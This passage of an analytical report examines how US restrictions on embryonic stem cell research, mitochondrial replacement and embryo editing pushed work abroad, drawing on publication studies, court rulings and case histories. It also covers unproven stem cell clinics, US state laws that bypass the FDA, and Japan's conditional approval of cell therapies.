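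American scientists also worked with partners abroad, and almost 30 percent of their embryonic stem cell papers had foreign co-authors. Between 2002 and 2010 they partnered with scientists in flexible countries at 3.9 times the rate they did with scientists in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described the field as a good one to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue it.

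Publication counts leave out experiments that nobody attempted, the cost of a second laboratory, and most of what companies learned and kept to themselves. Vakili and colleagues credited a paper to every country with an author on it, so an American who sent the restricted step to Israel still added a paper to the American total. In Gawrylewski's *Policies stymie stem cell progress*, Brian Salter of King's College London objected to an earlier study by Levine that ranked 16 countries by their output. He said that publications measure only the science and don't account for the regulation of clinical trials and patents.

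Furman and colleagues also found a few bad years for American stem cell research that an average over a decade can hide. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how often American and foreign authors cited each group afterwards. Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses RNA interference, which the policy did not restrict, to estimate what would have happened in stem cell research without the policy. For example, if Americans cited the stem cell papers as often as foreigners did before 2001 but only 60 percent as often afterwards, and the balance in RNA interference stayed the same, the method would attribute a 40 percent fall to the policy.

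American output fell an estimated 35 to 40 percent below the expected level overall. The gap was widest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59 percent, and averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 American output was statistically indistinguishable from the expected level. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors dipped in 2001 but showed no further effect. The recovery began before most state grants arrived, so private donors and foreign partners probably contributed more to its first years than Proposition 71 did.

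The size of the fall is doubtful for two reasons. The estimate for 2001 was already 51 percent, but Bush spoke in August of that year and a paper usually takes at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty before the announcement may have caused some of the fall. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also object to the comparison with RNA interference. Any competent molecular biologist could take up RNA interference, while embryonic stem cells were scarce and hard to keep alive, so the two fields would have spread differently under any policy.

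Löser and colleagues counted only papers that reported original experiments with the cells. By that measure, Americans produced 41.2 percent of the world's papers from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 percent from 2007 to 2011. Even in 2003, the low point in the citation study, they produced 14 of the 31 papers. These counts are too small to rule out an early setback, but they make a collapse unlikely.

Even a steady American share might have been larger without the policy. Löser and colleagues also counted papers on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells to behave like embryonic ones. In that almost unregulated field, the American share was 67 percent in 2008 and 49 percent in 2011. Americans might have had a similarly large share of embryonic stem cell papers without the restrictions. But some of them may have taken up reprogrammed cells because of the restrictions,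 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The step that shrank

The policy most directly affected new cell lines, which Moon and Cho (2014) examined separately in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*. They sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 into three overlapping groups: deriving lines, turning stem cells into other cell types, and medical uses. Only 94 papers concerned deriving lines.

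| Period | American derivation papers | With foreign co-authors | US share of derivation papers | US share of all embryonic stem cell papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| 2002–2005 | 5 | 4 | 14% | 30% |
| 2006–2008 | 30 | 20 | 27% | 31% |

In the four years after Bush's speech, the American share of derivation work fell by almost half, while the American share of the whole field rose. China, South Korea and Britain increased their shares of derivation in the same years. The percentages for the first two periods are based on only a few papers, and the search terms for derivation included general ones such as "in vitro fertilization", so the exact figures are not very reliable. But Moon and Cho found that the fall in 2002–2005 was statistically significant when compared with the American share of all embryonic stem cell work.

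Across the whole period, 70 percent of American derivation papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 37 percent of American papers on turning stem cells into other cell types and 23 percent of those on RNA interference. Americans who derived lines also tended to choose partners in more permissive countries. They seem to have moved the restricted step abroad, although co-authorship does not show which laboratory had the embryos. Both American derivation papers from before the end of 2001 also had foreign partners, so the practice began before the policy.

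Moon and Cho attribute the fall to the 2001 ban on deriving lines with federal funds, but the Dickey-Wicker Amendment had already forbidden that for five years. The 2001 policy instead stopped scientists from using federal grants to study new lines. Most American laboratories could not afford to study those lines without federal grants, so the policy probably reduced derivation by reducing demand. Germany's cut-off date is supposed to work the same way.

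Derivation accounted for less than a tenth of the field, so a fall in it hardly shows in the total, which helps to reconcile the studies. Most other work needed only a cell line that the scientist was allowed to use, and many scientists could manage with the approved lines or find another funder. The early fall in derivation, which supporters of the policy could count as a success, was temporary, and some of the work that disappeared from American laboratories probably took place in other countries.

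The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy had probably helped work on non-embryonic stem cells, because more federal money went to it. If so, the American share of papers on non-embryonic stem cells was a little higher than it would otherwise have been, which makes it more striking that the share for embryonic ones was no lower.

### Did scientists leave?

In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain. He had made the decision before Bush's speech, but gave political uncertainty as a main reason. Many people expected others to follow.

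Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists in the autumn of 2005 and received 365 usable replies, then put similar questions to 1,029 scientists in less controversial fields. Among laboratory heads, 34 percent of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were more inclined to leave, by about one point on a ten-point scale, even after Levine adjusted for general features of those states, such as low salaries.

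The same research found that heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as their counterparts in other fields to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year, according to the California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). But 34 percent of all the job offers that stem cell scientists reported came from California, against 11 percent in the other fields. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* adds that there were too few foreign offers for firm conclusions, and that scientists who receive offers do not necessarily move.

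Many things besides the law influence where a scientist works. When Levine asked laboratory heads to name the most important factor in a possible move, 37 percent chose the strength of the network of collaborators and 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research. A later study, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, found that permissive policies helped predict which countries scientists preferred, but that China appealed mainly to American scientists of Chinese origin. California offered permissive rules and a great deal of money without requiring anyone to leave the country, which is probably one reason Pedersen's departure did not start an exodus.

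Uncertainty remained a problem after Obama's order. In 2010 a court temporarily stopped federal funding for the research. California Healthline's *Survey* reports that of 370 scientists surveyed afterwards, 50 were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell work and 34 were turning away from it.

### The measures of January 2026

The federal government tightened its funding conditions again in January 2026. On 22 January NIH (2026) announced that it would no longer support research using human fetal tissue from elective abortions, either in its own laboratories or through grants. It had funded 77 such projects in the 2024 fiscal year. On 23 January it stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry and asked the public whether other methods could replace these cells.

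Under the registry pause, as under the 2001 cut-off, federal grants can pay for work on old lines but not on new ones. But scientists now have 503 approved lines, more than 200 of them with mutations linked to disease. The NIH notice also reports that laboratories have been submitting fewer lines and that the last approval was in December 2023. NIH support for embryonic stem cell research has been roughly level since 2019, while its support for induced pluripotent stem cells has grown.

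NIH defends both measures mainly on scientific grounds. It argues that organoids, chips lined with living tissue and computer models can now do much of what fetal tissue did, and that reprogrammed cells can replace embryonic ones in some research. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, also gave a moral reason, saying that publicly funded research must reflect "the values of the American people".

The International Society for Stem Cell Research asked NIH to lift the pause. According to the Progress Educational Trust, the society argued that embryonic stem cells remain the standard against which scientists judge reprogrammed ones, and that new lines could fill gaps in the current collection. Treatments made from embryonic stem cells are in late-stage American trials for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. A *Nature* editorial warned that organoids do not yet reproduce the biology of fetal cells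 accurately. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology also wants NIH to resume registering lines, but it asked for more investment in reprogrammed cells too (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*), so the two camps agree on that part of the programme.

The society also argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money cannot pay for deriving lines anyway. That is probably too strong, since evidence from 2002 to 2005 suggests that people make fewer lines when federally funded laboratories cannot use them. But with so few lines now coming forward, the pause can reduce the number made only slightly, and it may also do little harm to research for the moment.

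The fetal tissue decision is likely to disrupt more work immediately, because it affects projects that NIH was already supporting. Private and state funders can still take them over, as they did with embryonic stem cells, but it is too early for publication data to show whether they have. Comments on the registry closed on 24 April 2026, and NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since.

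## What followed when researchers and companies took embryo work abroad?

American stem cell laboratories that lost federal money could look for another funder. But a doctor who wants to start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, no matter who pays. The FDA has been unable to give that permission since December 2015.

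The obstacle is a rider to the FDA's budget, similar in kind to the Dickey-Wicker Amendment. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (Macintosh, 2026) explains that a clinic must apply to the FDA and wait for approval before trying a new technique of this kind. Under the rider, the agency may not even acknowledge receiving an application, according to *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* (Chan, Palacios‐González and Medina Arellano, 2017). Congress did not make the techniques a crime, but it kept the approval requirement and barred the only agency that could grant approval from doing so. Congress has kept renewing the rider, and Local 10's *South Florida couple’s IVF journey leads to overseas fertility procedure* (2026) reports that it was still in force in June.

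### One embryo, two countries

The best-known case of taking such work abroad involved mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In the procedure, an embryologist moves the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg whose own nuclear DNA has been removed, so the child gets nearly all its mitochondria from the donor. Embryologists call this spindle transfer if they do it before fertilisation and pronuclear transfer if they do it afterwards.

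John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York with a branch in Guadalajara, Mexico, used spindle transfer for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children and several pregnancies to mitochondrial disease. Their son was born in April 2016, so the pregnancy began before the rider took effect, when the FDA could still consider applications. Zhang would have needed the agency's approval to carry out the whole treatment in New York. Early reports placed the whole procedure in Mexico, but a correction by Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) to *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* notes that Zhang's team later reported collecting and rebuilding the eggs in New York. According to the review *Three-parent babies*, the team rebuilt five eggs, and only one of the resulting embryos had normal chromosomes. The clinic froze that embryo and shipped it to Guadalajara,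 where staff thawed it and placed it in the mother's womb. She returned to New York to give birth.

So the new and difficult work stayed in New York, and only the embryo transfer, a routine part of fertility treatment, moved abroad. Zhang compared his technique to an iPhone, "designed in California and assembled in China".

Several bodies could have stopped Zhang. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022) reports that the clinic's ethics board in Mexico approved the method and the consent form, but no American board approved the work on the eggs in New York. The FDA did not tell Zhang to stop until August 2017, sixteen months after the birth, when he was already advertising the technique to older women with no mitochondrial disease. The rider, by then in force, prevented the agency from reviewing the technique but not from enforcing its rules. The agency's letter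 said that both creating such embryos and exporting them broke federal regulations, according to an account quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*. Zhang took down his company's website and said he would comply.

Zhang had also said that in Mexico "there are no rules". Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano disputed this, arguing that Mexican federal law prohibits some uses of the technique and that some states prohibit others. They had assumed that the egg work took place in Mexico, which weakens part of their case. With Chan, they still maintained that the team may have broken federal rules on medical research. If they and the FDA are right, this was partly rule-breaking and not only arbitrage, because Zhang may have broken the law in both countries. Splitting the treatment between them probably still protected him, because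 each country's authorities saw only half of it.

Chan and colleagues call this "scientific tourism" and argue that it harmed Mexico. Mexican legislators were already arguing over assisted reproduction, and the publicity gave conservative groups a reason to demand tighter laws. A scientist like Zhang can go elsewhere if the law changes, but most Mexican scientists cannot. Mexico also gained no expertise, because the skilled work happened in New York. These harms are plausible, but the paper appeared a year after the announcement and is mostly a warning about what might follow. It doesn't identify a Mexican law that passed because of Zhang.

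### The licensed route in Newcastle

Britain changed its law in 2015 to allow mitochondrial replacement, but only to prevent mitochondrial disease. The HFEA, which already licensed embryo research, must license the clinic and then approve each patient. The Newcastle Fertility Centre received the first clinic licence in 2017.

The HFEA confirmed the first births in 2023, with fewer than five by April of that year, according to Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three ‘Parents’*. The clinic published its results only in July 2025. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, report that the HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided. The clinic had done most of the selection before applying, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that the HFEA's review was lax. The clinic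 received 196 referrals and offered 36 women the simpler option of testing ordinary embryos and transferring one with little faulty DNA.

The companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025), compared pronuclear transfer with embryo testing. Of the 22 women who reached the fertilisation stage for pronuclear transfer, 36 percent became pregnant, as did 41 percent of the 39 women who had embryo testing. Pronuclear transfer led to eight births, including a pair of identical twins, with one more pregnancy continuing. It also led to more very early losses after a positive pregnancy test.

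The most useful safety finding concerned the mother's mitochondria, a few of which always travel with the nuclear DNA and might multiply later. In five of the eight babies, the standard blood test found no faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, it made up 5, 12 and 16 percent of the mitochondrial DNA, which is below the level thought to cause symptoms. The team had also analysed 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment, and none had more than 3.9 percent. The embryologists had scored how much of the mother's cell material came across in each procedure, and the scores were unremarkable for the babies with 12 and 16 percent. So careless laboratory work probably does not explain those two results, and the faulty DNA may have multiplied or become concentrated as the embryos grew. Nobody could have narrowed the explanation down this far without the spare embryos and the scores.

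All eight children were developing normally when the papers appeared. One had needed treatment for a heart rhythm problem and high blood fats, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment. The doctors could not say whether the procedure caused any of these conditions. In response, they arranged a heart examination at three to six months for every child born this way.

Eight children are too few, and still too young, to show whether the technique is safe. Katherine Drabiak makes this point in the title of her commentary, *We don't know if the babies born from mitochondrial replacement therapy will still develop mitochondrial disease* (2025). The clinic's licence requires it to offer follow-up, but parents may refuse. British rules have also limited what scientists can learn, because they forbid testing embryos made by pronuclear transfer for leftover faulty DNA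 before using them. Hyslop and colleagues say the treatment reduces risk but does not remove it.

### What science learned from each route

Zhang's case showed that spindle transfer could produce a living child, and did so several years before Newcastle's first birth. That speed mattered to the couple, but the case gave anyone assessing safety data on only one boy, whom the team reported to be healthy at seven months. The consent form included a plan to follow him until he was 18, but Johnson and Bowman found that little information had come out since, and the parents declined further testing.

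Work abroad, like licensed work, can produce useful knowledge. A trial in Greece, run with the Barcelona company Embryotools, used spindle transfer on 25 women who had repeatedly failed to conceive by IVF. British law would not have allowed this, since the women had no mitochondrial disease. Six babies were born, and in one of them the mother's mitochondrial DNA had risen to between 40 and 60 percent. This was harmless because her mitochondria were healthy, but the same rise in a carrier's child could cause disease. Hyslop and colleagues cite the result as a reason for caution about their own patients. Dagan Wells of the University of Oxford later told Callaway (2025) that his team had found carried-over mitochondria in two of seven children from Greece. The Greek team worked under a looser rule, but its results were valuable mainly because it tested the children and published what it found,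 including the bad news.

The trial provided much less evidence on whether the technique helps infertile women, because it had no comparison group. Three of the six women under 36 had a baby, as did three of the 19 who were 36 or older, according to Liu (2026), in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, a Chinese account of an investigation by the journal *Nature*. Macintosh relies on recent studies to argue that the American barriers harm infertile patients. The barriers may do so, but results like these cannot show how many of the women would have conceived without the technique.

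Clinics have offered the technique without waiting for better evidence. In 2018 NPR's *Clinic Claims Success In Making Babies With 3 Parents' DNA* reported from a clinic in Kyiv that was offering it for infertility, apparently the only one in the world doing so openly. *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women* (2019) reported that doctors at a Ukrainian clinic had concluded that it did not help women of 37 and over. Yet in July 2026 *Nature* identified clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas advertising it as a way to raise the chances of having a baby. One in Kyiv sells packages starting at $7,400. Scientists interviewed for the investigation feared that many children had been born without any long-term monitoring.

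The business has also proved easy to move. Local 10 reported that when war interrupted one American patient's plans for treatment in Ukraine, her doctors moved to Albania and brought the egg donor with them, and the patient followed. The rider has therefore kept the technique out of American clinics, but American patients can still get it abroad, and the FDA receives no safety data from them.

### Human-monkey embryos in Kunming

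In a second case, the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported in July 2019 that a team led by Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, a Spanish biologist then at the Salk Institute in California, had made embryos containing both human and monkey cells. Its source was a collaborator, Estrella Núñez of the Catholic University of Murcia. The newspaper also reported that the team had worked in China to avoid legal problems.

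The scientific paper followed in *Cell* in April 2021, with Tao Tan of Kunming University of Science and Technology as first author. The team injected 25 human stem cells into each macaque embryo six days after fertilisation, and a day later found human cells in 132 embryos. After ten days 103 were still developing, and by day 19 only three were alive. None were transferred to a womb. The team wanted to learn how human cells communicate with those of another species, partly in the hope of one day growing human organs in pigs.

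American law influenced the choice of location less than the newspaper report suggests. The United States had no federal ban on the experiment. Under its 2009 guidelines, NIH would not fund putting human stem cells into early primate embryos, and in 2015 it paused funding for similar work in other animals. Both rules restricted only federal funding, so a private donor could have paid for the experiment in California.

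The donor would also have needed a supply of monkey embryos and a way to keep them alive for almost three weeks. Weizhi Ji's primate laboratory in Kunming had both. In 2019 his group was one of two in China to publish methods for growing monkey embryos in a dish to about day 20, and the experiment could not have run as long as it did without such a method. Ji was a senior author of the 2021 paper, and the work was only partly "led from abroad" because it was a collaboration in which the Chinese partner had the scarcest resource.

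The two explanations are hard to separate completely. The United States has large primate centres too, but they depend on NIH money, which could not pay for this experiment. The funding rule may therefore have influenced which country had the right facilities. Still, repealing it in 2018 would not have given the Salk Institute Ji's animals or his methods, so the facilities probably mattered more in the short run. The ethics committee in Kunming was best placed to stop the work, but it gave its approval. There is no sign that anyone broke a law.

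### Preventive and the Emirates

Editing an embryo's nuclear DNA raises larger fears than replacing its mitochondria, because it could change almost any inherited trait. The same rider applies to both. Nobody is publicly known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo since He Jiankui did so in China in 2018, but two American companies now say they want to make embryo editing safe.

Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, November 2025) reported that Preventive had been looking for places that allow embryo editing and was considering the United Arab Emirates. According to people familiar with the conversations, its executives had said privately that they had identified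 an interested couple with a genetic disease.

Preventive could keep its laboratory in the United States and would have to go abroad only to transfer an embryo to a womb, the same step that Zhang moved. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely told KTVU Fox 2 for *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025) that the company would first have to edit many embryos in dishes and watch how they grew. That is legal in much of the United States with private money. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could “Open the Floodgates”* (Tangermann, 2026) describes similar work done in 2026 by a team at Columbia University in New York, which edited two sites in the DNA of one-cell embryos with support from the embryo-screening company Nucleus Genomics.

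The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, attributes its interest in other countries to regulatory restrictions at home and denies wanting to evade oversight. His defence is reasonable in that an American company cannot get the FDA to consider its evidence, however good, so leaving the country does not by itself show that it fears scrutiny. But moving would support his account only if the company chose a country whose regulator can examine the evidence and refuse, rather than one that has never considered the question.

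It is unclear which description fits the Emirates. The Independent's *Sam Altman and husband reportedly working to genetically engineer babies* calls it a country where embryo editing is legal, but cites no statute. The Emirates does have laws in this field, including a 2019 federal law on assisted reproduction and a 2023 decree on the use of the human genome. Permission to edit embryos in a laboratory may not include permission to implant them, as the American rules show. The claim of legality should be treated as unverified until an Emirati authority, or a lawyer who has studied both laws, explains what they permit. Preventive does not appear to have announced a trial there or a pregnancy anywhere.

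### Origin Genomics stays in New York

Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, is arguing against the rule from within the United States. She announced her first embryo editing company, Manhattan Project, in August 2025 and told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". *Q&A* (Cross, 2026) reports that by March 2026 she had closed it and started another. The new company, Origin Genomics, is testing its technology on cells in New York. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and that it thinks the ban may be due for reconsideration.

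The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes heritable editing, distrusts Tie's publicity, which is no substitute for oversight. In *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, the group criticised the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, for inviting her to a public debate in April 2026, because it thought the invitation lent credibility to a profit-seeking venture. The worry is fair, since Tie can decide what her company discloses. But her critics can at least read her plans and respond to them, which nobody could do with Zhang's until after the baby was born.

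Origin also wants something more modest from Washington than legal permission to make babies. If Congress dropped the rider, the FDA could review an application, but it could still reject it or first require years of animal and laboratory evidence. Some observers told NPR in 2025 that the Trump administration's support for IVF and dislike of regulation might bring a change, but Congress does not appear to have made one as of early December 2026.

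## How did unproven stem cell clinics spread, and did regulators loosen their rules to compete?

Fertility patients who fly to Kyiv are a small part of a larger trade. Clinics around the world sell injections of what they call stem cells for conditions ranging from bad knees to Alzheimer's disease, usually without trials showing that the injections work. Few of them use embryos. In *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, the bioethicist Turner (2021) found 1,480 American businesses selling such treatments, three of which advertised embryonic stem cells. Most use cells from the patient's own fat or bone marrow, or from donated umbilical cords and other birth tissue. But the clinics avoided rules in much the same ways as embryo researchers did, and had paying customers to support them. Several governments relaxed their rules on cell treatments while the trade was growing.

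### Selling a treatment without a trial

The FDA sorts products made of human cells by risk. The riskiest count as drugs, which need clinical trials and approval before sale. Cells need no approval if a clinic has only "minimally manipulated" them and they will do the same job in the body as before, but they must meet rules against spreading infection. The FDA does not regulate tissue that a surgeon removes and puts back into the same patient during the same operation, as in a skin graft. Many clinics claimed that their products belonged in one of the two categories that need no approval, a form of the renaming route.

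The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, describes one such business. Its doctors removed fat by liposuction, broke down the tissue with enzymes, removed the fat cells with a centrifuge, and returned the rest to the patient by injection, drip or inhalation. They advertised the mixture for dozens of conditions, including cancer and Parkinson's disease, and called the work "patient-funded investigational research". They had treated thousands of people. One treatment typically cost $8,900, and a course of twelve cost $41,500. Other doctors could join their network by buying a cell-isolating machine called the Time Machine for about $30,000.

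The doctors argued that they were practising medicine, which American states regulate, and that their same-day treatment was a single operation. A trial judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed the decision. Federal law defines a drug as any article intended to treat disease or affect the body, and the court applied that definition as written. It also found that the exception for surgery did not apply, because the doctors took out fat and put back something else. Two other appeals courts had already ruled that similar products need approval, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Confirms Certain Stem Cell Products Require FDA Premarket Approval* (2024). The Supreme Court then declined to hear the clinics' appeal, as BioNews' *Unproven stem cell treatments* reports. The FDA won on appeal seven years after it inspected the clinics in 2017.

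Clinics found most of their patients by advertising online. Sleeboom-Faulkner (2025) points out in *Regulatory Immunity and Immune Tolerance in Regenerative Medicine* that some also used the government's database of clinical trials to list studies that patients paid to join, which suggested official oversight.

A company that loses to the FDA can also move the forbidden step abroad. Regenerative Sciences, in Colorado, multiplied patients' stem cells in culture before injecting them into painful joints. The FDA called the product an unapproved drug in 2010. An appeals court agreed in 2014 and said that an exemption for doctors would "create an enormous gap" in the law. The company's Regenexx network kept selling same-day procedures in the United States, while patients who wanted cultured cells could go to a clinic in the Cayman Islands. After an FDA warning letter in 2012, Celltex, a Houston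 company that stores and multiplies patients' cells, arranged for patients to receive them in Mexico. As in Zhang's case, much of the business stayed in the United States.

In *Current and emerging global themes in the bioethics of regenerative medicine*, Chan (2017) agrees that some clinics relocated to avoid enforcement. But she warns against blaming the trade on lax foreign rules, because clinics were also thriving in the United States and Australia.

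### Counting the clinics and the injured

Turner and Knoepfler searched the web for phrases such as "stem cell therapy", analysed the sites they found, and counted 351 American businesses with 570 clinics (*Selling Stem Cells in the USA*, 2016). They told MinnPost that the numbers were probably low (*Hundreds of US clinics promote unproven stem cell therapies*, 2016). Knoepfler, a stem cell researcher, estimated on his blog, The Niche, that tens of thousands of Americans a year might be getting unapproved treatments (*New paper with Leigh Turner shows huge American stem cell clinic industry*, 2016).

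Turner kept searching for the next five years, adding Google Maps and automatic alerts for new businesses. By the end of March 2021 he had found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics. Only 56 of the businesses published prices, and their median price was $4,000.

Better searching explains some of the fourfold rise. In *The FDA and the US direct-to-consumer marketplace for stem cell interventions*, Knoepfler and Turner found about 90 to 100 new business websites a year between 2014 and 2016. At that rate, and with no closures, there would have been roughly 850 businesses by 2021. The other 600 or so must reflect a mixture of better detection and faster growth, but the two counts are not enough to separate them.

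A pause in FDA enforcement could explain any faster growth. According to BioNews' *Unproven stem cell treatment industry in the USA*, the agency generally held off on enforcement from November 2017 to May 2021 to give clinics time to find out whether their products needed approval. It still won an injunction against one company, sent 14 warning letters and wrote to about 400 other businesses. But few clinics used the time to comply, many new ones opened, and most were still selling when the period ended. Many Americans no longer needed to travel for an unapproved treatment. Turner notes that studies of online advertising found more of these clinics in the United States than in any other country, including the former centres of stem cell tourism.

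Weak enforcement mattered elsewhere too. India confines nearly all stem cell treatments other than bone marrow transplants to clinical trials, yet clinics sell them openly. Vaishnav (2025), in *The Indian regulatory framework and the surge of unproven stem cell therapies*, blames unclear laws, unenforceable guidelines, and state regulators who work independently of the central one. China prohibited unauthorised stem cell treatments in 2009, the same year its premier visited Beike Biotech, a company that provided them. Beike kept operating and provided about 25,000 such treatments in its first decade.

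The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Must Stamp Out Sales of Illegal Regenerative Medicine Products* (2021) reports that stem cell injections and other unproven treatments had injured more than 300 patients. The FDA thinks many injuries go unreported. Nobody knows how many people the clinics have treated, so the risk to each patient is also unknown.

Injuries to travellers are even harder to count, because the damage is often found by doctors in a different country from the clinic that gave the injection. In one well-documented case, a 66-year-old man went to clinics in China, Argentina and Mexico after a stroke, and they injected stem cells into the fluid around his spinal cord. A mass grew there, his legs became paralysed, and tests showed that most of the cells in the mass were not his own. Doctors in Boston described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016.

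### The states that bypass the FDA

Some American states now have laws allowing what the clinics were already doing. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to stem cell therapy* (2025), in force since July 2025, lets physicians treat orthopaedic problems, wounds or pain with stem cell therapies that the FDA has not approved. That covers most of the existing trade, since 85 percent of the businesses in Turner's 2021 survey claimed to treat pain and 47 percent advertised treatments for orthopaedic conditions.

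Florida does impose conditions, but none requires evidence that the treatment works. The cells must come from an accredited, FDA-registered facility. Patients must sign a consent form, and advertisements must say that the treatment is unapproved, in type as large as any other in the ad.

Emily Mullin, writing in *WIRED* in 2025, linked the law to a growing "medical freedom" movement and to the federal health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has promoted the idea. Wyoming's legislature unanimously passed a Stem Cell Freedom Act in 2026, effective July, and K2 Radio lists Utah, Texas and Montana as moving in the same direction. An Arizona bill on unapproved stem cell treatments passed the state Senate 18 to 12 and was before the House in April, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1214* (2026).

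Wyoming's law covers only the patient's own cells. Its co-sponsor Eric Barlow, a state senator and veterinarian, argued in Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Lawmakers Move To Bypass FDA On Stem Cell Treatments* (2026) that "a cell from your body is not a drug used in your body". The Ninth Circuit rejected much the same argument for processed cells in 2024, but its rulings do not bind courts in Wyoming.

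Federal drug law overrides state law, as The Niche's *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation* (2026) points out, so a doctor who follows Florida's statute may still be breaking federal law. But Knoepfler has complained on The Niche that the FDA has done little about unproven cell treatments in recent years, and he expects more states to pass such laws if the agency does not challenge them. The states would then have changed the rule in practice without the legal power to do so.

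### Japan's conditional approval

Governments may influence each other in a similar way. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner (2019) argued in *Science* that international competition makes governments accept weaker evidence for cell treatments, and that a country that does so encourages others to follow.

Their account begins in South Korea, which approved three stem cell products in 2011 and 2012 and a fourth in 2014. Because of concerns about the evidence, the national health insurer would pay for only one of them. Some people in Japan nonetheless saw the approvals as a lead that Japan should overcome. A 2012 presentation to a Japanese cabinet committee noted that Korea had recently approved five times as many cell products as Japan. A paper from a government economics institute presented it as a problem that Korea was ahead in selling such products while Japan was ahead in research.

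Japan changed its law in 2013, and since November 2014 a Japanese company with a cell product has been able to apply for conditional approval after small studies that suggest the product is reasonably safe and likely to help. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials, and the third and largest tests whether it works. Conditional approval lasts for up to seven years, during which the company sells the product and collects the missing evidence. National insurance can pay for the treatment in the meantime, so Chan and others object that patients and taxpayers are funding the company's research.

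The first product to use the new route was HeartSheet, a sheet of muscle cells for patients with severe heart failure, in 2015. Too few patients had joined its follow-up study by December 2018, so the health ministry gave the company three more years. That month, the regulator conditionally approved a treatment for spinal cord injury based on one small, unpublished study without a control group. National insurance agreed to pay almost 15 million yen (about $140,000) per patient. A ministry panel did eventually reject HeartSheet for full approval as unproven, but not until 2024, nine years after it reached the market.

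Other countries reacted long before that result. India's regulator cited the Japanese model when it conditionally approved a stem cell product in 2015, and an expert group convened by the British government had already warned that Japan's law put Britain at a disadvantage.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "Europe and Japan have outpaced the United States" in giving patients access to cell therapies. Its model legislation led to the REGROW Act, a 2016 bill that would have let companies sell cell treatments after the second phase of trials. The bill died in committee. Congress later created a faster review track for regenerative treatments but still required FDA approval.

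American ideas had also influenced Japan. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group in Illinois, had published a proposal to sell drugs to patients during the second phase of trials. A Japanese anti-tax campaigner translated an early version and used it to lobby the government. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner do not claim that Heartland alone caused Japan's reform. The institute later called the Japanese system "a model for America", which made its own proposal look like a foreign success.

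### Permissive rules as something to trade

Sleeboom-Faulkner (2025), in *Regulatory Brokerage and Its Regulatory Violence*, sees these reforms as part of a wider practice she calls regulatory brokerage, which means using regulation to gain a competitive advantage by exploiting or creating differences between countries. A country with permissive rules can offer foreign scientists access in return for equipment, money or expertise.

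For example, Kawasaki Heavy Industries wanted to run a clinical trial of a robot that processes stem cells, but considered Japan's rules too slow. In 2012, with help from a Japanese development agency, it reached an agreement with Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. The university would get advanced equipment, and the company expected permission for a trial in return. The Thai scientists understood this, and one recalled thinking there was "no such thing as a free lunch". But they would not bend their rules, because they thought favouritism would damage Thailand's scientific reputation.

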